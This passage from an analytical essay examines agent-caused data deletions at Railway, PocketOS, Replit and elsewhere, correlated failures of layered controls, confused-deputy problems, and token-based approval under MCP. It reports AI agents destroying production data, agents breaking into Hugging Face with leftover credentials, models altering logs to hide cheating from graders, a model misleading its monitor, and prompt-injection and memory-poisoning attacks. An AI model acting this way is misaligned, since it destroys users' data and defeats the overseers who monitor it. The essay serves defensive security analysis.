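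That argument is somewhat weak, because a company can often fix in a week something it had good reason to leave alone. But Railway's reasons were weak by April, because it had already decided that volume deletions needed an undo period and had built one. In an earlier post announcing the undo period, Abdelwahab wrote that accidental deletions aren't "a skill issue" and blamed the tools people use to manage their infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to an API without the undo period.

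PocketOS could also have taken precautions that Railway couldn't, by keeping the token away from the agent and storing a recent copy of its data with another company. Each company relied on an untested assumption about the other. Crane assumed that Railway's token could do only the job PocketOS had created it for, while Railway assumed that whoever held a token intended every request they sent. Railway's change was the more efficient remedy because it protected every customer at once, including those who had left a token in a forgotten file.

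### Can predefined tools prevent an agent from going rogue?

In the April 28 post, Abdelwahab also recommended connecting agents through Railway's MCP server. Abdelwahab wrote that because Railway chose the server's tools in advance, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

PocketOS's agent called the API directly, with a token it had found, instead of using that server. Abdelwahab acknowledges that this bypassed the protections Railway had built elsewhere. A short list of tools restricts an agent only while the agent has no other route to the resource, so the MCP server can't provide complete mediation while a working API token is on the same machine.

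The claim is doubtful even for agents that stay on the server. In May 2026, Railway listed seven tools, six of which had narrow purposes, such as listing projects. The seventh passed requests in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent. A week before the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) had called this tool "the escape hatch for multi-step work". Because the tool accepts any request in words, the fact that it is predefined does little to restrict what an agent can ask for, and safety depends on what Railway's agent is allowed to do.

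Railway's main answer is to "stage" changes, saving them as proposals until the user reviews and applies them. This seems to have worked for one customer in May. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) believed that Railway's agent had replaced a volume and erased its data. Railway's support bot pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes marked "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them. Nobody in the thread confirmed that the data was intact, but the screenshots are fairly strong evidence that it was.

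Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes did not help in a July incident, because the data was overwritten without any volume being deleted. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux (2026), a Railway customer, describes asking Railway's agent to install a new program beside a live application. The agent created a database for the program but entered the live database's details in the program's settings, and the program overwrote the live data. The customer had no backup. Railway's support bot refused to restore the data because the loss came from a "user-initiated" action, which it said included anything Railway's agent does for the user. The bot also insisted that the customer's plan included backups, but apologised after the customer sent a screenshot showing that it didn't.

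By December 2026 the server offered many more tools, including some that delete backups and reset database passwords. Railway labels destructive tools and says that "Clients that respect these hints will prompt for confirmation." The client is the program that connects the agent to the server, so this confirmation is an upstream control and Railway can't guarantee it. The server rejects project tokens, Railway's narrowest kind, because it has to identify a user for billing and audits. Customers who connect through a login page can still choose which projects to expose. Railway advises customers to keep the server away from critical environments where possible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an agent can't go rogue.

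### Three other reported deletions

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change working software. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent called this a catastrophic failure on its part. The freeze was a rule for whoever was working on the software, but the database still accepted the deletion. Locking the database during the freeze would have enforced the rule at the resource itself.

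A year later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. The case involved Supabase, a database host, and Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and only backups limited the damage, saving part of the data. The error resembles the one at PocketOS, but the model was newer, so a better model hadn't removed the need to limit what the credential could do.

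The problem isn't confined to databases. In the third case, an unsupervised agent with access to a television production's server reportedly erased a finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. As in the other cases, the agent already had the access it needed. A server that let the agent add files but not erase finished ones would have prevented this loss and still let the agent do much of its work.

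### Why these reports can't give a failure rate

The number of such cases doesn't show whether agents are dangerous or safe, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened.

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often agents cause deletions, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose journalists report 20 deletions in a year. The reported rate is one in 50,000 if agents worked on live systems a million times that year, and one in 5 million if they did so 100 million times. If only one deletion in 50 becomes public, the true number is 1,000, and the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of 5,000.

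The publicity an incident gets also depends on more than the harm it causes. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, while antjanlaban's post about the same API request received one reply. Companies that lose data have good reasons to keep quiet, and Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that many more such incidents are happening unnoticed. Check Point sells protection against them, so his claim is a reasonable suspicion rather than a measurement.

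Limits that work are especially likely to go unreported. If an API refuses a deletion because the token's permissions are too narrow, the developer sees an error message and the refusal gets no press coverage. danniel-porto's case became public only because the customer thought the limit had failed. A collection of incidents therefore includes many cases where a limit was missing and few where one worked, which would make limits at the resource look less effective than they are.

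Even the details of a famous case can be unreliable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the PocketOS incident in its public monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in that entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", although PocketOS recovered its data. The Mondaq commentary calls the deletion request "unauthenticated", but the central problem was that the request authenticated successfully. Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. Anyone compiling statistics from these accounts would have to decide whether to classify the incident as a permanent data loss, a temporary one or an authentication failure.

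The reports are still good evidence that a particular sequence of events is possible. One well-documented deletion was enough to justify a 48-hour delay, because the delay had little downside and the loss could have ended a small company. Railway could now also calculate its own rate by dividing the number of API deletions customers cancel within the 48 hours by the total number they request. That figure would leave out overwritten databases and mistakes nobody noticed in time, but unlike a collection of news stories, it would include the deletions that went as intended.

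## Are layered controls independent of one another?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended protecting each security objective with "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". It reasoned that a group of agents would then have to get past all of them at once.

Two controls are statistically independent if learning that one missed a harmful request doesn't change the chance that the other missed it. Controls from different suppliers on different machines can still be dependent, because some harmful requests are hard for any control to recognise.

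### How often do two controls miss the same request?

Suppose a second AI model in the harness reviews each refund the shop's agent proposes, and a filter at the gateway reviews it again. Each control misses 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 1% of 1% of harmful requests, or 1 in 10,000, get past both.

Now suppose that 1% of harmful requests are hard to catch, perhaps because they come with a convincing forged receipt, and that each control misses 90% of these. For its average miss rate to stay at 1%, each control must miss only about 0.1% of the rest.

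| Harmful requests | Share of the total | Each control misses | Both controls miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 90% | 81% |
| All others | 99% | About 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| All together | 100% | 1% | About 1 in 123 |

Together, the two controls now let through 81 times as many harmful requests as independent controls would, even though each still detects 99% on average. Their suppliers could truthfully advertise that rate whether or not the controls were independent.

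Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula and apply it to two programs that watch a network for intruders:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A(x) is the chance that control A misses a particular request x, and Q_A is its average over all the harmful requests the controls will face. The last term is the covariance of the two controls' miss rates. It is positive if A and B tend to miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch the requests the other misses. In the refund example, the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is about 0.0080, so the covariance accounts for almost all the joint misses. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was also much larger than the product in some software experiments.

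More controls of the same kind don't help much. A third one with the same weakness would reduce joint misses only from 1 in 123 to about 1 in 137, while three independent controls would miss one in a million. The shop would do better to replace one of the two with a control that misses 5% of every kind of request, hard or not. On its own, that control would miss five times as many requests, but the new pair would miss only 1 in 2,000. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini warn against simply buying the two detectors that score best individually.

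### An agent that keeps trying

Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both controls may be too high. If attempts are independent, an agent that makes 10,000 of them has about a 63% chance of passing both controls at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000). If the chance per attempt is 1 in 123, the agent has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 86 attempts.

These figures can be too pessimistic because they are based on every attempt having an independent chance of success. For example, a fixed rule against refunds above the original charge will block the same $4,000 request every time the agent repeats it.

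The figures are too optimistic for an agent that learns from refusals. It can change its approach until it finds the hard kind of request, and from then on each attempt has an 81% chance of getting past both controls in the example. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about human attackers. A system's owner can't predict when someone will find the first hole, so probability is still the right tool for estimating that. But once attackers find it, they may use it intensively until someone closes it.

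An agent may also be able to defeat the controls one at a time. Suppose two independent controls each fail on one attempt in 100. An agent that has to beat both in the same attempt needs 10,000 attempts on average, but one that can keep its access past the first control while it works on the second needs only about 200. OpenAI's agents built on earlier progress in this way, using credentials and notes that previous agents had left behind. OpenAI's reasoning that an attacker must defeat every control at once therefore holds only if defenders notice and undo each breach, for example by replacing stolen credentials, before the agent gets through the next control.

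### Separately written programs that failed together

Decades before AI agents, engineers debated whether redundant programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a few programs of ordinary reliability can make one extremely reliable system.

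In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share of their programs that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

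They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks one condition at random for both coins, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%. Neither coin affects the other. The extra percentage point arises only because both coins face the same condition.

The effect can be much larger for software. In one invented but plausible case, a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases where adding programs made things worse, because most programs got certain inputs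 wrong and outvoted the rest. That danger is specific to voting, because in a chain where any one control can refuse a request, the others can't overrule a correct refusal.

#### The 1986 experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted 28th program.

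Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

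Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher doesn't explain the shared failures. Some came from the same mistake. For example, four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson later found that programs with seemingly unrelated mistakes could also fail together, because the same unusual input triggered a fault in each. Comparing the code of two controls may therefore not show whether they will miss the same requests.

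Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment measured casual classroom work and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, which had different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were at least as reliable as the critics' wherever comparable figures had been published. They add that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

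The reply is convincing on this narrow point, but the experiment doesn't show that layers are useless. A single program failed on about 70 inputs in 100,000 and groups of three failed on about 4, so redundancy still reduced failures about 17-fold. Knight and Leveson also caution that they tested only one small problem and the result may not extend to others. Agent controls such as a sandbox and a refund cap differ more from each other than the 27 programs did, because they do different jobs. Two models that both judge whether a request looks harmful are much more like those programs.

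Language models have made it cheap to produce extra programs, which were once expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many programs written from the same specification. If one model writes all of them, they could easily share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

### What controls on an agent have in common

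The formula assumes that on any given request, one control's miss doesn't cause the other's. Even this assumption often fails in agent systems because their controls share parts. A single fault or condition can then defeat several controls at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

| What the controls share | How one problem can defeat several of them |
|---|---|
| A credential | A thief passes every check that asks only for that credential |
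| A proxy | If the sandbox and the network control both make an exception for the proxy, a flaw in it gets around both |
| An administrator | One mistake or one stolen account can turn off the gateway's rule and the payment service's cap |
| A source of policy | A wrong number in the central policy reaches every component that copies it |
| Similar models as agent and monitor | Text that misleads the agent may mislead the monitor too |
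| The agent's own account as evidence | If the agent is mistaken or lying about its actions, the monitor works from false information |

OpenAI's shared credential and its package proxy are examples of the first two. Hugging Face had a less obvious common cause. It protected its private code with both credentials and network restrictions, but a single break-in to its production systems gave the agents a way past both layers. They collected credentials for the code repositories and for the virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved outside machines join a company's internal network. They then used the VPN credentials to connect an outside machine and get around the network restrictions.

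Using similar models for the agent and its monitor is a concern because both may read the same text. Kim and colleagues list tool names and descriptions among the places where an attacker can plant instructions. If the monitor receives the same tool description as the agent, the attacker can try to fool both with the same text. A monitor from another developer might resist text that fooled the agent, but different training doesn't guarantee this, just as different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes.

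A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent, as Anthropic's did when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that its environment was simulated. The remedy is to give the monitor evidence that the agent can't edit. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed to alter the tool-use record affected the logs that its graders and monitors received. Those logs were therefore not written by the agent, although the monitor could still have misjudged them.

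### When one defence weakens another

Adding a control can also make the existing ones less effective. The designer Don Norman argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that many attempts to improve security and safety, by experts as well as amateurs, weaken the systems they are supposed to protect.

OpenAI's package proxy, for example, was meant to control which software came in, but it became the agents' way onto the internet and could also have delivered an attack to test machines. The proxy stored trusted container images, which are ready-made packages for setting up a test machine. In July, agents got it to store their own image under a trusted image's name. Any test machine that asked for the trusted image could then have run the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did.

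Every added component that holds a powerful credential is another place it could be stolen from. If each of five components has a 1% chance of leaking the shop's refund credential in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 4.9%. A new filter that needs its own copy of the credential is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than the added exposure causes.

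Extra controls can also overload the people who respond to them. Suppose five filters each wrongly flag 2% of the shop's 200 daily refunds. A staff member has four refunds to review if the filters all flag the same ones, but about 19 if their mistakes are independent. Controls that catch different attacks often raise different false alarms too, so greater independence can mean more refunds to review. Someone who has to approve 19 harmless refunds every day may stop reading them carefully, which weakens the human approval that the filters were meant to support.

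### Guards who rely on other guards

So far we have assumed that each control works equally well whether or not others exist, but this may not hold for people. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined proposals to station more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and warned that adding guards could reduce security. An extra guard might secretly work for the attackers, which is a common-cause failure if the other guards trust that person. Guards might also shirk because they expect a colleague to notice a problem, and managers might take greater risks because they feel well protected.

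Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) tests how much the conclusion about shirking depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard lowers it by 15% of its current level. Both calculations treat the guards' remaining failures as independent.

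| Guards | Combined effectiveness, losing 15 points each time | Combined effectiveness, losing 15% of the current level each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The collapse at six guards results from modeling the loss in effectiveness as a subtraction. Bunn considers the other model more plausible, since people experienced in guarding large facilities do use large numbers of guards. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, overall effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. More guards can also help one another, for example by making a two-person rule possible. Nobody had published data on how much guards shirk, so the table can't show how many guards a facility should have.

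A software filter works the same whether or not another filter exists, but the people who choose its settings, investigate its alerts and pay for its maintenance might become less diligent. I know of no reason to expect engineers to be immune to this, but nobody appears to have measured it for controls on agents.

#### Free riding between companies

Shirking can also be a rational choice. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models parties who each pay for their own effort but all benefit when the system works. The outcome depends on how their efforts combine:

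- If reliability depends on the total effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar spent does all the work and the others do nothing.
- If it depends on the best single effort, like the highest of several walls around a city, the result is the same.
- If it depends on the weakest effort, like the lowest point of one wall, the party with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone.

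Suppose a run of bad refunds would cost the shop $100,000 and the payment service $10,000, and prevention costs the same for both. The shop keeps spending on prevention until another dollar would save it less than a dollar. That is more than the payment service would have spent alone, so the payment service spends nothing. Total spending is also too low, because the shop ignores the payment service's $10,000 loss.

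When any one control can stop a bad refund, protection depends on the strongest control. A diagram of the system might then show five layers when only one company has put serious work into its layer. If several companies store the same credential, a thief needs only the worst-protected copy, so adding companies makes the system less reliable.

Varian's model is a theory without data, and it assumes that the parties can judge one another's efforts. A payment service usually can't inspect a shop's harness, so it may protect itself out of caution. The model also leaves out reputation and regulation, which can give a company other reasons to act.

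### Separate owners and separate tests

Companies can reduce both the shared causes of failure and the shirking. If one team runs the gateway and another sets the payment service's cap, with separate administrator accounts and separately maintained rules, a single mistake is less likely to disable both controls. Each team is also responsible for its own limit, whatever the other team does.

Separate ownership alone doesn't prevent free riding, which is easiest when the owners are different companies. Varian's remedy varies with how the owners' efforts combine. If reliability depends on their total effort, the owner that can prevent failures most cheaply should pay for the losses those failures cause others. If it depends on the weakest effort, the law should set a standard of care and make only owners who fall below it pay. The US market access rule resembles the second remedy, since it requires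 brokers to have certain kinds of controls and regulators can fine those that lack them.

The company should first test each control with the others turned off, so that its owner can't take credit for what another control caught. It should then run all the controls on the same harmful requests and count the requests that every control misses. In the refund example, 10,000 realistic test requests would produce about 81 of these joint misses, compared with one if the controls were independent. Littlewood and Strigini recommend reporting results by type of attack as well. A 90% miss rate on convincing receipts matters much more to the owner of the next control than a 1% average.

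Tests can reveal strong dependence more easily than they can prove independence. To be 95% confident that two controls jointly miss fewer than 1 request in 10,000, a company has to run about 30,000 harmful test requests without a joint miss, and the requests have to resemble what agents will really try. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A refund system can tolerate a higher failure rate, but a company that handles millions of requests may have the same problem.

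Testers can overlook the same problems as the builders. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Bunn recommends that people outside the guard force design its exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Using different testing methods also helps. Littlewood and Strigini point to research in which combinations of fault-finding methods did better than independence would predict, because one method tended to find what another missed. For the shop, one team could forge receipts while another looks for forgotten credentials.

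OpenAI recommends that companies continually use their own AI agents to try to break their security guarantees, since several harmless-looking changes can combine to create a gap. This would catch some causes of failure that controls share soon after they appear. But if the testing agent and the monitor run on the same model, the tests may miss the same requests that the monitor misses.

Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. A third model that reads receipts would add little to the shop's two existing reviewers. A payment service that compares each refund with the original charge uses different evidence, which a convincing receipt cannot change.

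## Can a resource check upstream approval instead of assuming it?

The payment service can't see the shop's staff approve a refund above $100. It can either assume that the harness obtained their approval or require proof. If it requires proof, staff still make the decision upstream, where the customer's message and photographs are, but the payment service issues the refund only after checking evidence sent with the request.

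### The confused deputy

A working credential is weak evidence of approval, a problem that predates AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

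The operating system did check the request, but it checked the compiler's authority, which was genuine. The customer had no authority over the billing file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and could not show which it was using.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write debugging output in that directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to put files there. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but then found that some programs needed more than two.

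Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit its use. A customer would therefore give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not have given the compiler one.

The shop's tool server is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's credential for the payment service and takes requests from an agent that reads text from strangers. If a planted line in a receipt leads to a refund, the payment service correctly finds that the shop is allowed to issue refunds. PocketOS's token had the same weakness, since it showed Railway that the holder could delete a volume but not that anyone wanted it deleted.

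### Checking one approval

Suppose a $300 chair arrives with a cracked leg and a staff member approves a full refund. The shop's approval system issues a token, and the agent sends it to the payment service with the request. The payment service can check the token without seeing any of the conversation:

1. It checks who issued the token. The approval system signs each token with a secret key, and the payment service verifies the signature with a matching public key that the shop registered in advance.
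2. It checks that the token is meant for this payment service. A token for the shop's email provider fails here even if the signature is genuine.
3. It compares the permitted action and object with the request. This token permits one refund of up to $300 on the chair's order, so a request to refund the lamp fails.
4. It checks that the token hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before. Otherwise an agent that lost its connection could send the same approval twice.
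5. It checks that the sender is the program that received the token from the issuer. The sender proves this with a key of its own, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.
6. If one agent gave the token to another, it checks that each handover kept the permission the same or made it narrower.

The second check relies on resource indicators, an internet standard under which a program asking for a token names the service it wants to use. The issuer can then write that name into the token.

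For the sixth check, there are two main ways to narrow a permission. The first is token exchange, in which an agent sends its token to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one to use at the next service. The new token can record both the user and the agent acting for them. The authorization server has to take part in every handover, and it sets how narrow the new token is.

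The holder of a macaroon can narrow the permission it grants without contacting the issuer. The issuer uses a secret to calculate a code from the token's contents. To add a restriction such as "only the chair's order", the holder calculates a new code from the old code and the restriction, then passes on only the new one. The next agent can't recover the old code, so it can add restrictions but can't remove any. The payment service repeats the calculation from the beginning and accepts the token only if the final codes match and the request satisfies every restriction.

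Biscuit tokens also let each holder add restrictions. They use public-key signatures, so a resource can check a token without holding the secret needed to create new ones.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a restriction helps only if the resource can interpret it. The payment service can apply "no more than $300" but not "only if the chair is really broken". It should refuse a token that contains a restriction it can't evaluate, because ignoring the restriction would widen the permission.

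### The Model Context Protocol's rules of July 2026

Many agents already use tokens under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits have passed 400 million, though one developer can download them many times.

These optional rules cover tool servers that clients reach over the web. A server running on the user's own computer should get its credentials from its environment instead. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the client must name the intended tool server both when it requests authorization and when it collects the token, even if the authorization server doesn't support resource indicators. The client must also send the token with every request.

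The July revision also has the client record which authorization server it chose and, if the reply names a server, check that the two match. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorization server could trick the client into sending that server a code or token from an honest one.

If a token's scope is too narrow, the server should list the scopes the client needs, and the client can then request a wider token. An agent can therefore start with permission to read orders and wait until a customer needs a refund before asking for permission to issue one. However, the client is supposed to request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so over a long session the agent's token can become much broader than its current step requires.

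Most of these ideas are older than the July revision. Model Context Protocol (2025) made resource indicators mandatory that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, says the 2026 changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

#### Why a tool server may not pass on the agent's token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server that calls another service to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

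Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives several reasons to forbid forwarding the agent's token, even though forwarding would be simpler. Forwarding can bypass rate limits and other controls that a service bases on whom the token is meant for. Investigators may also find the wrong identity in the logs, because a request can appear to come from somewhere other than the server that sent it. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

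The ban also creates a risk, because a tool server that uses one token for the whole shop can become a confused deputy. Token exchange could keep the agent's and the user's identities in the new token. But Surapani and colleagues note that the protocol's authorization rules cover only the step from the client to the tool server, so the rules don't ensure that these identities reach the payment service.

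The protocol's guidance describes a confused deputy problem. Some tool servers use one fixed identity with an outside service for all their clients. Once a user approves that identity, the outside service may skip the approval screen next time, so an attacker's client can use the approval the user gave for a different client. The tool server must therefore get the user's approval for each new client itself.

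Written rules don't protect servers that ignore them or apply them badly. Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the family of standards the protocol's rules are based on, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

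### An experiment with forged approvals

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a component that approves requests fails. In its chain of four software roles, a supervisor passes a task to a researcher, which retrieves information. A validator then reviews the task, and an executor carries it out on a database built from the headers of 1,000 Enron emails.

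Safin and colleagues compared an executor that accepted the validator's approval with a stricter one that required a signed, single-use token for the specific task and separately looked up whether a policy permitted the action. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each main condition. The same AI model served as researcher and validator.

In the attack called memory poisoning, a program replaced the validator and approved everything without consulting the model. The program also had the signing secret, so it could attach a valid token to each forged approval. The trusting executor carried out every unsafe action, while the executor with both checks carried out none.

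They then tested the two checks separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks:

| What the executor checked | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Neither the token nor the policy | 100% |
| The signed token only | 100% |
| The policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The signed token added nothing here because the attacker could sign anything. Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The experiment never tested an attacker without the secret, which is the kind tokens are mainly meant to stop, so it doesn't show that tokens are useless. Still, the results support an independent policy much more than they support the token.

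The policy's perfect score also may not carry over to a real company, whose policy would probably contain mistakes. In the main tests, the policy was a copy of the researchers' own labels for which tasks were unsafe, so blocking every unsafe action showed only that the executor obeyed the policy. The researchers repeated the attack with a hand-written list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

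#### The forged document

In a second attack, the validator worked normally, but the researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that someone had already approved the task. No unsafe action went through, even with the trusting executor, because the validator treated the claim as suspicious. But it also treated legitimate work as suspicious, blocking 59% of safe tasks with the trusting executor and 49% with the stricter one, a difference that could easily be chance.

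Safin and colleagues then added a filter, another call to the same model, which removed claims of prior approval before the validator read them. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The validator now wrongly approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's firm checks stopped all of those, which made a more permissive validator less risky. The forged claims were conspicuous, though, and a subtler document might fool both the filter and the validator. All the results also come from one model in one system.

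### How much can a compromised agent reach?

Dantuluri and Sundi studied what happens when one agent delegates work to another. They first examined whether common tools for building agents limit a hijacked agent by default.

| Tool or standard | How they examined it | Built-in limits on a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected its code | None |
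| AutoGen | Inspected its code | None |
| Model Context Protocol | Read its authorization rules | Partial |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen aren't presented as authorization systems, and developers can add their own controls. The finding is about how the frameworks behave without those added controls.

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. Whenever one agent delegates a task to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token limited to that task and tied to the receiving agent's identity. It checks the token before each tool call without consulting an AI model. Each check takes about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a reply.

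A simulation generated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised second agent could reach all 8,100 actions when the first agent shared its own broad token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The average of 1.5 mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. The more useful result is that the broker matched the second agent's access to its task, however large the rest of the environment was. Connecting the shop's refund agent to ten more services would make a shared token more dangerous without increasing the danger of a token for the chair's refund.

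The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to widen a token and to use an expired one. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but random guesses have almost no chance against a sound signature, so this test mainly detects programming mistakes. Another attack succeeded, as expected, because the attacker could present the victim's identity along with the victim's stolen token. The fifth check on the chair's refund would fail in the same way if a thief took both the agent's key and the token.

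These tests didn't use a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to the agent tools they examined. The measurements come from a separate demonstration program that they haven't released, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles.

The broker doesn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions. An agent with a token to refund the chair can still issue the refund to a customer whose chair was fine. The broker also doesn't detect a harmful sequence of permitted steps.

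### A credential but not a task

A narrow token is useful only if someone can describe the task narrowly enough. Surapani and colleagues trace how this would work for the calendar assistant that reads an invitation with a planted request for salary details:

1. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. The system grants permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The calendar returns the invitations, and the system labels their text as untrusted.
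3. The agent proposes to look up the user's salary. The control refuses, because the task doesn't include salary records and the proposal came from untrusted text.
4. The agent proposes to email an outside address. The control refuses again, because the task doesn't include sending email and untrusted text may not trigger it.
5. The system records the decision, and the user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow it.

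The control does not need to identify the planted text as an attack. It would also block the email if the agent had misunderstood the user.

A control at the email service receives only a valid token and an outside address. If the token also specified the task, the service could refuse the request because reading a calendar doesn't include sending email. It still couldn't detect that the address came from an invitation. An upstream component could attach that information to the request, but then the email service would have to determine whether to trust the component.

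Current systems generally don't tell the resource what task the agent was given. Surapani and colleagues examined a company's MCP server, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and a hypothetical arrangement in which agents from two organisations work together. All three gave the resource a credential that didn't identify the task, and none narrowed authority from one agent to the next. In Bedrock, for example, an agent calls a second agent using the permissions of its role, whatever the user asked for. These judgments rest on specifications, product documentation and one hypothetical case, so they don't show how often companies add the missing controls themselves.

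#### Can anyone write the task down?

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the agent finds one for $847. A token could limit the purchase to that destination and date, with a maximum of $1,500. But it would also allow a $1,400 ticket, because the payment service has no list of fares to check which ticket is cheapest. A token for exactly $847 would prevent this, but someone would have to issue it after the search and decide that the agent had searched honestly.

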